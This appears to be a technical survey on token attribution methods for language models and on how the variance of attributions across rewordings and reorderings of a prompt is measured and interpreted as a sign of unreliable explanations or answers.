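# Variance of token attributions across contexts as a sign of unreliable explanations of language models

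## Token attributions and the idea of treating their variance as uncertainty

A token attribution is a numerical score for how much one token in a prompt contributed to a language model's output. Tokens are the units of text that the model processes, usually words or parts of words. To find out why a model gave a particular answer, developers and auditors score every token, highlight those with high scores, and take the highlighted words as the reason. A token's score also depends on the surrounding text, and it often changes when that text does, even if the answer stays the same. Attribution variance is the spread of one token's score across different contexts, and some researchers treat it as a measure of uncertainty.

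In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) changed two words in a one-sentence review of a horror film. The review calls the film forgettable and more gory than psychological, but says it has plenty of Friday-night "excitement" and "milla power". Replacing "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage" left the text classifier's prediction correct and its confidence unchanged, but changed which words were highlighted. "Forgettable", "horror" and "gory" were no longer highlighted, while "highly" now was. The correlation between the word scores before and after the change was 0.18, where 1 would mean an identical pattern.

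An algorithm had searched for the synonyms that would change the scores most, so the example shows what can happen but not how often. It also concerns a classifier, which only picks a label. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in models that write text, where rewording an old instruction or reordering retrieved passages can change the scores without changing the output.

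There are three possible explanations for why the highlighted words differ between the two versions of the film review. The method that produced the scores may be at fault, in which case neither set of words should be trusted. Both sets may be accurate, because the classifier depended on different words in each version. Or the difference may mean that the classifier's answer rests on weak evidence. Deciding between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the scores are.

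### From a prompt to a number

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$ and $x$ is the text so far, then

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}.$$

The system picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ is therefore a product over steps:

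$$p(y_1 \mid x) \cdot p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_T \mid x, y_{<T}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer's tokens before step $t$.

An attribution method explains a single number, such as a logit, the probability of one token, or the log-probability of the whole answer. In the formulas below, $f(x)$ is the number the analyst chooses and $\phi_i$ is the score of token $i$.

### The main families of methods

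Leave-one-out occlusion is the simplest. The analyst deletes or masks one token, runs the model again and records the drop:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

The score has a plain meaning, but the text with a hole in it may be unlike anything the model met in training.

Gradient times input avoids deletion. Inside the model each token is a vector of numbers, its embedding $e_i$. The gradient measures how fast $f$ would change if that vector moved slightly, and the score combines the two:

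$$\phi_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}.$$

A gradient measures only how the output responds to very small changes in the input, so a token can matter a great deal and still have a gradient near zero if the output has levelled off.

Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $e'$, often a set of all-zero embeddings, to the real input:

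$$\phi_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

The scores then sum to $f(e) - f(e')$, a property known as completeness. But they depend on the baseline, even when the function and input stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each get a score of one half. With $(1,0)$, their scores are 0 and 1, respectively. Both results are correct for their own baseline.

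Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ tokens and $f(S)$ the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The score of token $i$ is its average effect when tokens arrive in random order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big].$$

The exact sum runs over every subset of tokens and becomes infeasible beyond about twenty, so analysts sample. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, also works by sampling. It masks random subsets, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them:

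$$\min_{w,b} \sum_k \pi(z_k)\,\big(f(x_{z_k}) - b - w \cdot z_k\big)^2 + \Omega(w), \qquad \phi_i = w_i.$$

Here $z_k$ is a string of zeros and ones marking which tokens are kept in sample $k$, $\pi$ gives more weight to samples close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits. With a particular choice of $\pi$ and no penalty, the fitted weights are the Shapley values. Because both methods draw random samples in practice, two runs on the same model and prompt give slightly different scores, and this estimator noise does not come from changes in context.

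Pooled attention uses numbers that the model computes anyway. In each layer $\ell$, several components called attention heads mix information from earlier positions, and head $h$ gives position $i$ a weight $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$. Averaging over $L$ layers with $H$ heads each gives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{(\ell,h)}.$$

A head multiplies the weight by a second vector, the token's "value", and passes on the result, so a token with a large weight still contributes little if its value has little effect on the output. Huang and Chan (2026) therefore warn in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that attention weights need not reflect a token's contribution.

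The families also differ in what an outsider must be able to see and in how much computation they use.

| Method | Access to the model | Computation for $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out occlusion | output scores | $n+1$ runs |
| Gradient times input | gradients | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | gradients | typically 20 to 300 steps, each with a gradient |
| Shapley values | output scores | up to $2^n$ runs; analysts sample |
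| LIME | output scores | one run per sampled mask |
| Pooled attention | internal attention weights | one run |

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A variance figure therefore applies only to the method used to compute it, and a token that looks unstable under LIME may look stable under pooled attention.

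### Fixing the target and the unit

Attribution scores from two contexts are comparable only if they measure the same thing. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that an attribution for generated text has no meaning until the analyst specifies five things: the score being explained, what stays fixed, which part of the output is the target, how the model generates, and which tokens may receive credit. The score and the part of the output together define the explanation target, which is the output quantity that the attribution explains.

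The choice of score might look like a technicality, since a token's probability and its log-probability rise and fall together. Nguyen tested it on 120 questions from a public question-answering set, using integrated gradients and an open model, OLMoE-1B-7B. With the model, text and method unchanged, the ranking of prompt tokens for the logit correlated at 0.57 with the ranking for the log-probability. Between log-probability and probability the correlation was 0.47. The gradients explain why:

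$$\nabla \log p_y = \nabla z_y - \sum_v p_v \nabla z_v, \qquad \nabla p_y = p_y \, \nabla \log p_y.$$

Unlike its logit, the log-probability of token $y$ depends on every competing token. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is $p_y$ times the gradient of the log-probability. Integrated gradients sums gradients along a path on which $p_y$ changes, so choosing probability or log-probability changes how much weight each part of the path gets.

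Some of this reordering may be numerical error. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and its selection can change abruptly as the input moves along the path. In a related test on 60 of the questions, Nguyen found that the scores missed their required total by a median of 47% even with 200 steps. Even so, a study that let the target change between contexts would record variance that the contexts had not caused.

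The unit of attribution also has to be fixed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) scores whole sentences, though its definition also allows words, paragraphs or documents. Its method, which resembles LIME, deletes random sets of sentences and fits a sparse linear model to the resulting probability of the original response. In one example, 32 such deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Larger units lose detail, but they are easier to track when the text is reworded, because a retrieved passage is still recognisable after a paraphrase even if its individual words have no counterpart.

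Cohen-Wang and colleagues also show how to attribute a single statement within a longer response. The target is then the probability of tokens $i$ to $j$, given the prompt and the response up to token $i-1$, rather than the probability of the whole response.

### Why generated text is harder

That last condition is harder to apply to a language model than to a classifier, whose inputs and output are separate. Each token a language model generates is an output once and an input at every later step, so a method can assign credit for a word to the prompt or to the words the model has just written.

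Nguyen gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token may receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely. If only the prompt may receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both attribution maps are right about something, but concluding from the first that the prompt hardly mattered is a mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

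In the test with 120 questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens with little or no content. When Nguyen made the generated tokens ineligible for attribution, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the earlier one, and nearly half of the top five tokens were different. These figures come from answers of at most 16 tokens, and the split could be quite different for long chains of reasoning.

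Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that holding the generated tokens fixed can also hide the prompt's indirect influence on the answer. Suppose a prompt has two sentences. The model first writes an intermediate result that depends entirely on sentence 2, then an answer that depends 80% on the intermediate result and 20% on sentence 1. If we count only direct influence from the prompt, sentence 1 gets all the credit for the answer and sentence 2 gets none. Walker and Ewetz pass the credit back through the intermediate result, so sentence 2 receives 0.8 and sentence 1 receives 0.2.

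Their procedure discards negative scores and assumes that influence adds up linearly. These are strong simplifications, but they report average improvements of up to 40% on tests of faithfulness. Nguyen would accept the direct count as a valid answer to the narrower question of which prompt tokens matter, given what the model has already written.

When a change of context leads the model to write a different answer, the analyst can compute attributions for either the original answer or the new one. Variance in the first case measures how much the attributions for a fixed answer change with context. In the second case, it also reflects changes in the answer itself.

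### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

People call an explanation "good" for at least three reasons, and an explanation can have one of these virtues without the others.

Faithfulness is how well an attribution matches what the model's output depends on. The usual test removes the top-scored parts and watches the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure the fall in log-probability of a response $R$ to a query $Q$ when the $k$ highest-scoring sentences disappear from the context $C$:

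$$\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C_{\setminus \text{top-}k}, Q).$$

A bigger fall means that the method found sentences the response depended on. One flaw in the test is that no other method can score higher than occlusion by sentence at $k=1$, because occlusion computes the quantity being tested. Huang and Chan add that removing tokens outright can create unnatural inputs, and the model's behaviour on these may tell us little about its behaviour on the original input.

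Plausibility is how well an attribution matches the words that people mark as important. A faithful attribution can be implausible. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, a faithful attribution points to the misread sentence, although no person would cite it in support of the claim. An explanation can also look sensible but have little to do with the model. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of university course notes, recounts a test by Adebayo and colleagues in which guided backpropagation, a popular method for images, produced similar images for a trained network and for one with random weights.

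Stability is how little an attribution changes when the context changes. Sarpong and Commey list a strict mathematical version, in which some constant $L$ limits the change in scores for any pair of inputs:

$$\|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|.$$

This condition doesn't require attributions to reflect what the model depends on, so a method that gave every token the same score would satisfy it perfectly. To infer faithfulness from stability, researchers add the assumption, set out by Jacovi and Goldberg in 2020, that similar inputs with the same output should have similar explanations. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022), by Ivankay and colleagues, relies on it. The assumption is a reasonable default, but a model can reach the same answer for similar inputs in different ways, and faithful explanations should then differ.

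### Two kinds of uncertainty about an answer

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and would shrink with more or better information, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the question. A model may show epistemic uncertainty when asked for an obscure official's birthday, spreading its probability over many dates because its training data did not establish the right one. The uncertainty is aleatoric when the model is asked to name a prime number below ten, where it may spread its probability over 2, 3, 5 and 7 because all four are correct.

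Simple measures of output uncertainty, meaning how unsure the model is of its answer, do not tell these cases apart. Token entropy is a common one:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Entropy is high whenever the next-token distribution is spread out, for whatever reason. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) describes a model that wrote the word "At" with a probability of only 0.252, though its reasoning was probably not in doubt at that point. Several other words could have started the sentence equally well.

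Attribution variance does not fit neatly into either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Any estimator noise in it is the analyst's uncertainty about the explanation, and more samples will reduce it. More samples will not remove the variance that comes from the context, which could reflect a gap in the model's knowledge, an ambiguity in the text, or an ordinary difference in which words influence the output most. The size of the variance alone does not distinguish these.

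### The two claims

The proposal to treat attribution variance as uncertainty contains two claims, and they need different evidence.

Claim A is that high variance marks an unfaithful explanation. If a rewording preserves both meaning and answer, the model has presumably computed the answer in the same way, so a faithful explanation should not change. If it does change, at least one version is wrong. Sengupta and colleagues adopt a strict form of this position, scoring explanations only where the output is unchanged and counting every change in attribution as instability of the explanation. The argument depends on the assumption that the model computes the answer in the same way after the rewording. Testing claim A requires an independent measure of faithfulness, such as the removal test.

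Claim B is that high variance marks an unreliable answer. The idea is that a model with solid knowledge relies on the same evidence however the question is phrased, while a model that is guessing is easily swayed by incidental wording. Testing claim B requires questions with known answers and a comparison with signals that take less compute, such as token entropy.

Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a model may rely on an outdated document however the question is phrased. Its attributions will then be steady and faithful, but its answer will be wrong. The film review may show the reverse, with a correct prediction but attributions that highlighted different words in different contexts.

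Researchers do not share a definition of variance in token attributions. In adversarial work, *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) and Ivankay and colleagues look for word changes that alter explanations without changing predictions. Other work builds stability scores. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds random noise to the embeddings, and separately compares active and passive versions of a sentence. In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare attributions across different texts that share a label. They offer the result as a proxy for consistent model behaviour, but acknowledge that it also includes noise from the explanation method.

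Other studies examine sources of variation other than context. *Shapley in Context* (2026) examines repeated calls to a model whose outputs may differ each time, and finds that rankings are stable except among tokens or features with nearly equal scores. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares variants of one model and reports a mean rank correlation of 0.637 between their attention-based token rankings.

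Work closer to claim B starts from the model's answer. *RePPL* (2025) combines uncertainty in how meaning propagates through the model with uncertainty in generation to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and Lusch, 2026) presents attribution scores alongside token entropies to direct users to uncertain or unstable parts of a response. A result for one of these measures does not necessarily hold for another, even if both are called stability or uncertainty.

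## How attribution variance across contexts is measured

To measure attribution variance, researchers usually choose a set of contexts, fix the model output to be explained, match tokens between versions of the text, put the scores on a common scale, compute how much each token's score varies, and combine these values into one number per explanation. They make different choices at each step, which can determine whether the same attributions count as stable or unstable.

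With $K$ contexts $c_1, \dots, c_K$, the variance of token $i$ is

$$V_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\phi_i(c_k) - \bar\phi_i\big)^2,$$

where $\phi_i(c_k)$ is the token's score in context $c_k$ and $\bar\phi_i$ is its average score. Suppose an analyst scores two tokens under four rewordings of a prompt:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Context 4 | Mean | Variance | Coefficient of variation |
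|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.0002 | 0.035 |
| Token B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.065 | 0.64 |

Both tokens average 0.40, so they would look the same on a heat map of average scores. Token A contributes about the same amount in every context, while token B scores higher than A in two contexts and much lower in the other two. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Many statistics packages divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$ when they compute a variance, which makes a noticeable difference with only four contexts and would give coefficients of 0.041 and 0.74.

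### Choosing the contexts

Sarpong and Commey leave open whether an attribution should be a distribution instead of a single set of scores, and what the spread of each score would then mean. When the spread comes from varying the context, its meaning depends on which contexts the analyst chose. Spread across paraphrases measures sensitivity to wording, and spread across shuffled passages measures sensitivity to order. If the analyst mixes the two, the spread is hard to interpret.

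Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, edited the texts they classified by swapping or deleting characters, replacing words with synonyms, deleting words, shuffling nearby words, and translating the texts into German and back. For two encoder classifiers, which read a whole text at once and return a label, the top-ranked word changed in 83% of cases after word deletion but in only about 3% after synonym replacement or back-translation. The average for these classifiers was 47%, but it depends heavily on the mix of edits.

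Analysts also differ in whether they draw contexts at random or search for ones that change the explanation. The search algorithm in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) replaces unimportant words, accepting only replacements that keep the predicted label and make the new explanation less like the old one. In one patient's description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The predicted diagnosis stayed the same, but the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh in the explanation. A search like this estimates how much someone could change an explanation deliberately, but it provides little information about the variance that ordinary rewording would produce.

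Many analysts then keep only output-preserving changes, which are changes to the context that leave the model's answer the same. This filter suits claim A, that variance is a sign of an unfaithful explanation, because an explanation should change when the answer does. The filter is less obviously right for claim B, that variance is a sign of an unreliable answer, because it discards the contexts in which the answer changed, and those may be the best evidence of unreliability.

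### Keeping the target fixed

The explanation target must be the same quantity in every context. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) use the log-probability of a whole output sequence. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, have it explain its answer, and compute one set of prompt attributions for the answer and another for the explanation. Because the prompt is the same for both, each token's two attributions can be compared directly, without having to match tokens across different prompts.

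In this design, the text that follows the prompt varies. An explanation can be 400 tokens long while the answer is short. The log-probability of a longer text is a sum over more tokens, so its attributions may be much larger. Raw variance would reflect this difference in length as well as any real change in which prompt tokens matter. Admoni and colleagues therefore compare the two sets of attributions with measures that do not depend on their overall size.

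Some commercial models return only text, with no probabilities. For these models, Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE*, alter words in the prompt, measure how far the output's meaning moves from that of the original output, and fit a linear model to these distances. If a new context changes the original output, the scores in the two contexts are based on distances from different starting points, so their variance is hard to interpret.

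### Matching tokens between versions

Computing $V_i$ requires identifying token $i$ in every context. This is easy when the analyst reorders whole passages around an unchanged question, but much harder when the edits fall inside the text being explained. Matching the wrong tokens can produce instability unrelated to the model.

Suppose "died" has the highest score in the sentence "The battery died after a week". It is the third word, but it becomes the second if the analyst deletes "The". A program that compares positions then records a change in the top word, although "died" still has the highest score. Reordering the words causes the same error.

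The flip rate of Zhang and colleagues shows how easily this can enter a formula. For $N$ texts $x_i$ and their edited versions $\tilde x_i$, they define

$$\mathrm{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{top}_1(x_i) \neq \mathrm{top}_1(\tilde x_i)\big], \qquad \mathrm{top}_1(x) = \arg\max_{j}\ \phi_j(x),$$

where $j$ is a word's position and the bracket counts 1 if the two sides differ. Read literally, this compares positions, and they do not explain how they matched words after deleting or shuffling them. The very high rates for those two edits may therefore be partly an artefact. One piece of evidence points the other way: for larger models that generate text, the same deletions gave a rate of only about 20%. Comparing positions would hardly produce so low a figure unless the top word usually stood near the start of the text.

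Ties could make an explanation look perfectly stable, because Zhang and colleagues break them by choosing the leftmost word. If a model is so confident that removing any single word leaves its probability unchanged at the available precision, every word scores zero and the first word is chosen in every version.

Matching words by spelling instead of position solves the deletion problem but fails for synonyms. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (Burger, Walter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient's complaint about heartburn in which "vomit" becomes "puked" and "lot" becomes "lots". In the original LIME explanation, "vomit" ranked third with a score of 0.35, and in the new one, "puked" ranked third with 0.34. The explanation has barely changed, but a comparison by spelling counts "vomit" as lost and "puked" as an unrelated new word.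 The two lists of six top words have three words in common out of nine distinct words, an overlap of 0.33. Treating "vomit" and "puked" as the same word raises the overlap to four out of eight, or 0.50.

Burger and colleagues then gave partial credit for a replaced word, based on how similar its vector was to that of its replacement. On a set of symptom descriptions, their search had reduced the overlap to 50% or less in 98% of attempts. With partial credit, this success rate fell to 8%, and for a measure based on differences in rank it fell from 92% to zero. Most of the apparent instability under these two measures had come from giving replaced words no credit. The correction may be too generous, since even unrelated words get some credit. The search was also optimized against the uncorrected measures, and one optimized against the corrected versions might succeed more often.

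Replacement can also merge two tokens into one feature, because LIME usually treats all occurrences of a word as a single feature. In their 2023 experiments on hate speech, Burger and colleagues changed "think" to "thinking" in a tweet that already contained "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME was now scoring two occurrences of the word together, which may account for at least part of the rise.

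Some researchers drop tokens that have no counterpart in the other context. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compares sentences with and without a negation, and leaves out the negation words so that the two lists of scores have equal length. The comparison therefore omits any attribution that moved to "not", even though that word is the most likely to explain a change in the output.

Sakib and colleagues average the similarity of score vectors over pairs of different sentences with the same label, and describe no step for aligning the words. Without one, the calculation pairs the fourth token of one film review with the fourth token of another, and these are usually unrelated. This may be one reason why the average similarity for one classifier was only 0.11. Replacing words with synonyms lowered it to 0.09, but their algorithm compares the reworded reviews with one another, not with the originals, so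 the drop does not measure how much rewording changed any particular explanation.

A safer procedure is to record each original token's replacement, new position or deletion while editing the text. The analyst can then compute variance over the matched tokens and report how much of the total attribution fell on unmatched ones. If the model splits a word into several tokens in one version but not in another, the analyst should add the token scores together and compare whole words.

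### Putting the scores on a common scale

Raw scores can rise or fall together from one context to another. Integrated gradients scores, for instance, add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value, so a context that raises the model's confidence may raise most of the scores. Analysts often convert scores to shares by dividing each one by the total absolute attribution in its context.

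This removes changes common to all the scores but makes each token's share depend on every other token's score. If A and B were the only tokens in the prompt, A's shares in the four contexts would be 0.80, 0.38, 0.66 and 0.40. A's coefficient of variation would rise from 0.035 to 0.32, although its raw score barely changed, while B's coefficient would fall from 0.64 to 0.40. The effect is weaker with hundreds of tokens, but one large and volatile score can still make every other token look volatile.

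Raw scores and shares are both valid. Raw scores track how much a token contributes to the target, while shares track how prominent it is in the explanation, so a study of what users see in a heat map would normally need shares.

### The spread of a single token

Variance is in squared units, which are awkward to interpret, and it tends to be larger for tokens with large scores. It also doesn't show whether the scores change sign. Scores running from −0.3 to 0.3 can have the same variance as scores running from 0.1 to 0.7, but in the first case the token sometimes counts for the answer and sometimes against it.

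The coefficient of variation corrects for size:

$$\mathrm{CV}_i = \frac{\sqrt{V_i}}{|\bar\phi_i|}.$$

The coefficient of variation is misleading when positive and negative scores nearly cancel, because dividing by a mean close to zero inflates it. A third token, C, has little influence in any context, with scores of 0.03, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.01. Its mean is 0.0025 and its coefficient of variation is 7.7, twelve times that of token B. An analyst who ranked the tokens by this measure would put C, the least important, first.

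Small scores can look unstable even without a change of sign. In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) ran explanation methods repeatedly on the same inputs and found almost no correlation between the size of a feature's score and its spread (0.13 on one dataset and 0.01 on the other). Their data were tables of numbers, and the variation came from noise in the estimator. If spread is similarly unrelated to size when the context changes, dividing it by the mean will penalise tokens for having low scores. Dividing by the mean absolute score helps a little, but C's figure only falls to 1.1, which is still higher than B's. Leaving out tokens below a minimum score is usually better.

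### Agreement between whole explanations

Instead of computing a spread for each token, many studies compare two complete explanations at a time. Spearman rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. If $r_i$ and $r_i'$ are the ranks of token $i$ in two contexts and there are $m$ tokens without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r_i - r_i')^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

A value of 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. Every rank counts equally, so reshuffling a hundred tokens with scores near zero can outweigh a change at the top. Cosine similarity, by contrast, uses the sizes of the scores, and a few large ones can dominate it:

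$$\cos(\phi, \phi') = \frac{\phi \cdot \phi'}{\|\phi\|\,\|\phi'\|}.$$

The choice between Spearman correlation and cosine similarity can change which attribution method looks more consistent. Admoni and colleagues applied both measures to the attributions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of common-sense questions. With integrated gradients, the average agreement between answer and explanation was 0.417 by Spearman and 0.017 by cosine. With LIME, it was 0.185 by Spearman and 0.082 by cosine. Integrated gradients therefore looks more consistent than LIME by Spearman but less consistent by cosine.

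Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman correlation because its values differ more among several explanations of the same answer. This helps them train models on pairs of better and worse explanations. But a measure's values can vary widely for reasons unrelated to accuracy, including noise in the order of unimportant tokens.

Top-$k$ overlap, or the Jaccard index, looks only at the highest-scoring tokens. If $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the sets of top $k$ tokens in two contexts,

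$$J_k = \frac{|A_k \cap B_k|}{|A_k \cup B_k|}.$$

The top-$k$ Jaccard index roughly reflects what a user sees in an interface that highlights five words, but it is coarse. With $k=5$, replacing one word lowers the index from 1 to 0.67 regardless of the word's rank, and reordering the five words has no effect.

The index becomes meaningless as $k$ approaches the length of the text. Madaan and colleagues used $k=8$ on a dataset with eight features, so even random scores agreed perfectly. Similarly, when full word lists are compared and words are matched by spelling, replacing $d$ of $n$ distinct words with new ones gives an index of $(n-d)/(n+d)$, regardless of the attribution scores. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) points out that lowering the index to 0.50 requires changing at least a third of the words, which is more than most paraphrasing can do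 without altering the meaning.

Rank-biased overlap takes account of order and gives more weight to the top. It computes the overlap of the first word, the first two words, and so on down to depth $k$, with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}.$$

Burger and colleagues chose rank-biased overlap in 2023 because it can handle lists of unequal length and words that appear in only one list. The analyst has to choose the parameter $p$, however, and the sum truncated at depth $k$ gives two identical lists a score of $1-p^k$, not 1, so scores for short lists need rescaling. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) uses average overlap, a related measure that weights all depths equally.

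The flip rate defined earlier is simpler still, since it depends only on whether the top token changes. With context 1 as the reference in the worked example, the top token changes in two of the three other contexts, so the flip rate is 0.67. The measure ignores the size of the change, so a top token that slips from 0.41 to 0.39 while its rival stays at 0.40 counts the same as one that drops to zero. *The Attribution Impossibility* uses "flip" differently, to mean that two features swap order when the model is retrained, with no change of context.

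To summarise more than two rankings at once, an analyst can average a pairwise measure or use Kendall's coefficient of concordance. If $R_i$ is the sum of token $i$'s ranks over $K$ contexts and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{m}(R_i - \bar R)^2}{K^2(m^3-m)}.$$

The measure of rank agreement runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It is 0 for tokens A and B because each ranks first twice, and this value does not show that one of the two scores hardly changed.

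Madaan and colleagues compared several such measures over repeated runs on a diabetes dataset. They tested LIME, a Bayesian variant of LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling), and CXPlain (which trains a second model to predict the scores). Higher numbers mean less agreement between runs.

| Method | Average standard deviation | $1 - W$ | Share of features that change rank |
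|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.011 | 0.058 | 0.375 |
| LIME | 0.014 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| BayesLIME | 0.031 | 0.862 | 0.75 |
| CXPlain | 0.048 | 0.546 | 0 |

CXPlain has the worst standard deviation but is the best at keeping features in the same rank. The figures in its row are also hard to reconcile, because $1-W$ should be zero if no feature ever changed rank. The two columns presumably use different rankings, for example one by signed score and one by absolute size.

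### Relative Stability

The measures so far take no account of how large a change the analyst made. A small edit that rearranges the explanation seems worse than a large one with the same effect. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, therefore divide the change in the explanation by the change in something else. Their Relative Input Stability is

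$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{x-x'}{x}\right\|_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)},$$

where $x'$ ranges over slightly altered inputs with the same predicted label, the divisions inside the norms work element by element, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Higher values mean less stability, despite the name.

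Two variants keep the numerator and change the denominator. Relative Representation Stability uses the relative change in the model's internal representation $\mathcal{L}$, and Relative Output Stability uses the change in its logits $h$:

$$\left\|\frac{\mathcal{L}_x-\mathcal{L}_{x'}}{\mathcal{L}_x}\right\|_p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|h(x)-h(x')\|_p.$$

Relative Representation Stability accounts for the fact that a model can process two inputs differently and still give them the same label. In a small network that Agarwal and colleagues trained, some altered inputs kept their label although their internal representations resembled those of the other class. The metric divides the change in the explanation by the change in the representation, so a given change in the explanation counts as less unstable when the representation has changed more.

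The formulas have practical problems. Dividing by the original attribution makes the result unstable when that attribution is near zero, as with the coefficient of variation. The result also depends on which version counts as the original. For example, token B changes by 600% from context 1 to context 2, but by only 86% from context 2 to context 1. The maximum can rise but never fall as the analyst tries more inputs, so a figure based on 50 altered inputs, as in their experiments, is not comparable with one based on 500. If an edit leaves the logits almost unchanged, which is the ideal output-preserving change, the denominator of the output version falls to $\epsilon_{\min}$, an arbitrary constant that then determines the size of the result.

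Agarwal and colleagues tested the metrics on tables of credit, bail and income data, where $x - x'$ has an obvious meaning. The difference is undefined for two sentences of different lengths. Using a fixed-length internal representation would solve this problem in the denominator, but the numerator would still require matched tokens.

### One number per explanation

A wrong-answer detector such as *RePPL* needs one score per answer, so using attribution variance for this purpose requires combining the variances of individual tokens. A plain average, the obvious choice, makes long prompts look stable. For example, tokens A and B have an average variance of 0.033. Adding 98 filler words whose attribution scores never change reduces the average to 0.0007, even though the variances of A and B stay the same.

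Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but makes the result depend on a single token, which may be an outlier. A compromise is to average over the tokens with the highest mean scores. The analyst should select these tokens using all contexts, because using the original prompt alone would miss tokens that become important only after a rewording.

### Sampling error and cost

A variance computed from a few contexts is itself a rough estimate. If the scores are approximately normal and the contexts independent, its relative standard error is

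$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}},$$

or about 47% with 10 contexts and 20% with 50. With 10 contexts, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly half the estimated variance to more than three times it. The gap between tokens A and B, a factor of 325, is large enough to survive even with four contexts. A factor of two would not be.

Attributions are often not normally distributed. A token may score low in most contexts and very high in a few, which makes the error in the estimated variance larger. If $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, the relative standard error becomes $\sqrt{2/(K-1) + \kappa/K}$. With $\kappa = 3$ and $K = 10$ contexts, it is 72%.

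Picking the token with the highest estimated variance makes the estimation error worse. Suppose a prompt has 200 tokens with equal true variances and independent errors. With 10 contexts, the largest of the 200 variance estimates will typically be more than two and a half times the true value, even though that token is no more variable than the rest.

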